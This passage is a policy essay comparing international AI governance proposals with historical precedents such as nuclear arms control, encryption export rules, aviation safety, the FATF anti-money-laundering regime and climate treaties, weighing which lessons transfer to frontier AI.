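Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary case. The US government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export until the late 1990s. Determined users abroad obtained them anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that experts were still discovering in 2023.

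Training a frontier model requires thousands of scarce chips, much as building a bomb requires scarce uranium or plutonium. Once someone has copied the finished weights, controlling them is more like controlling encryption software. An agreement based on the nuclear precedent would therefore have to rely mainly on controls applied before training ended.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

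*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere. They also argue that software is harder to detect than uranium, that companies lead the work on AI, and that no AI event has frightened governments as Hiroshima did.

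Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on close similarity. Strategists can adapt nuclear concepts. Under one proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", rivals would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary data centres. Nuclear history can also widen the range of proposals people take seriously, since governments in the 1940s discussed handing nuclear technology to an international authority.

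This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a radical plan for AI would work. Officials once discussed a radical plan for nuclear weapons, which is only a reason to consider one for AI. Hatz also cites Boudreaux's argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of what would make AI stable.

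Others think governments can cooperate without much trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could work inside AI companies as they do in nuclear plants and banks, questioning staff and using AI agents to search company records for violations. These proposals address the technical problem of detecting cheating, but the rivals would still have to let the inspectors in.

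### Aviation and finance as models

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers aviation to nuclear weapons as a model, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is part of ordinary life. It cites an American air traffic failure in late 2026, when controllers used standing procedures to land more than 3,500 planes safely over four hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets aviation's common rules. Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* credits American aviation's success to independent crash investigations and a system that lets crews report near misses without fear of punishment. Foreign airlines adopted the resulting standards because their insurers and partners demanded them.

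AI developers could copy aviation's reporting of near misses almost directly. But aviation became safe by learning from crashes that were terrible but did not threaten everyone. Airlines also have a strong reason to follow shared rules, because a plane that does not meet them cannot land abroad, whereas a company can train a dangerous model without needing another country's permission.

Trager tries to supply such a reason in a proposal published in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. The proposal draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. FATF assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, but does not inspect the banks itself. It puts governments that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Members must apply extra scrutiny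 to transactions involving blacklisted countries, and many banks stop doing business there. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

The AI body would work similarly. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. It could check countries' laws without sending anyone to a laboratory, and would collect data from the companies that supply computing power. Members could refuse to buy AI services from poorly regulated countries or to sell them chips. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, and South Korea its memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set this up within months, and expects China and the United States to join if their trading partners do.

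The proposal fits Hoffman and colleagues' results unusually well, because it combines a fairly small founding group with economic penalties. Speed is another advantage, since FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Trager's figures for FATF measure whether countries join and, to some extent, whether they comply, not how much money laundering falls. A blacklist also works best against countries that need the members more than the members need them, and the two countries that matter most for frontier AI are the least likely to be that dependent.

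Finance also provides a domestic model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis has proposed an equivalent for frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on one, but that its effectiveness would depend on the details of its design. Those details could differ greatly between two bodies modelled on FINRA.

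Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make a broader objection to borrowed rules, comparing them to hasty software patches that solve today's problem but make later repairs harder. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. In the meantime, imperfect borrowed tools may still be better than none, which is probably why governments keep using them.

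### Warnings are lessons too

Several writers find climate governance more useful as a warning than as a model. Villalobos and Maas want deadlines in any AI convention because of the slow pace of the climate treaties, and Ana Palacio would correct the lack of consequences under the Paris Agreement.

Hatz's review supports this way of using history. Discovering that a policy would not work for AI is useful, and the differences between the cases can show this. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see an AI agreement that begins with American allies and American chips the same way. Toby Ord, in another study in the review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the secret American bomb project. Rivals may likewise learn an AI company's methods and stay close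 behind, so the company should not plan to postpone its safety work until it has a long lead.

A warning drawn from a past treaty depends on a claim about causes just as much as a success story does. Some writers conclude from the Kyoto Protocol that binding targets drive countries away, and others that a treaty should not exempt the fastest-growing emitters. Both readings fit the American refusal to join, but they suggest different designs for an AI treaty. Critics can also choose cases that suit their argument, citing Kyoto and leaving out Montreal. A warning is most reliable when it concerns a problem that has recurred in many agreements, such as slow negotiation.

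### From possible to feasible

Even if AI governance had all the right features, it might still fail, because AI may require a higher standard of success. The Montreal Protocol survived years of smuggling and secret CFC-11 production, but a ban on a dangerous kind of AI might fail the first time someone broke it.

The best reply is that predictions of failure have a poor record too. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Nuclear controls were violated, but they were still worth having because every country that did not build nuclear weapons lowered the risk. An AI agreement that only delayed the most dangerous systems, or reduced the number of developers working on them, could be valuable for the same reason.

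Some useful restraint may not need an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would have roughly six months' less new material to learn from, so the United States might keep most of its lead. This weakens the claim that neither country can slow down without a treaty, but it does not show that one country's restraint would last or spread. The American ban on CFC sprays, for example, did not keep world production down for long.
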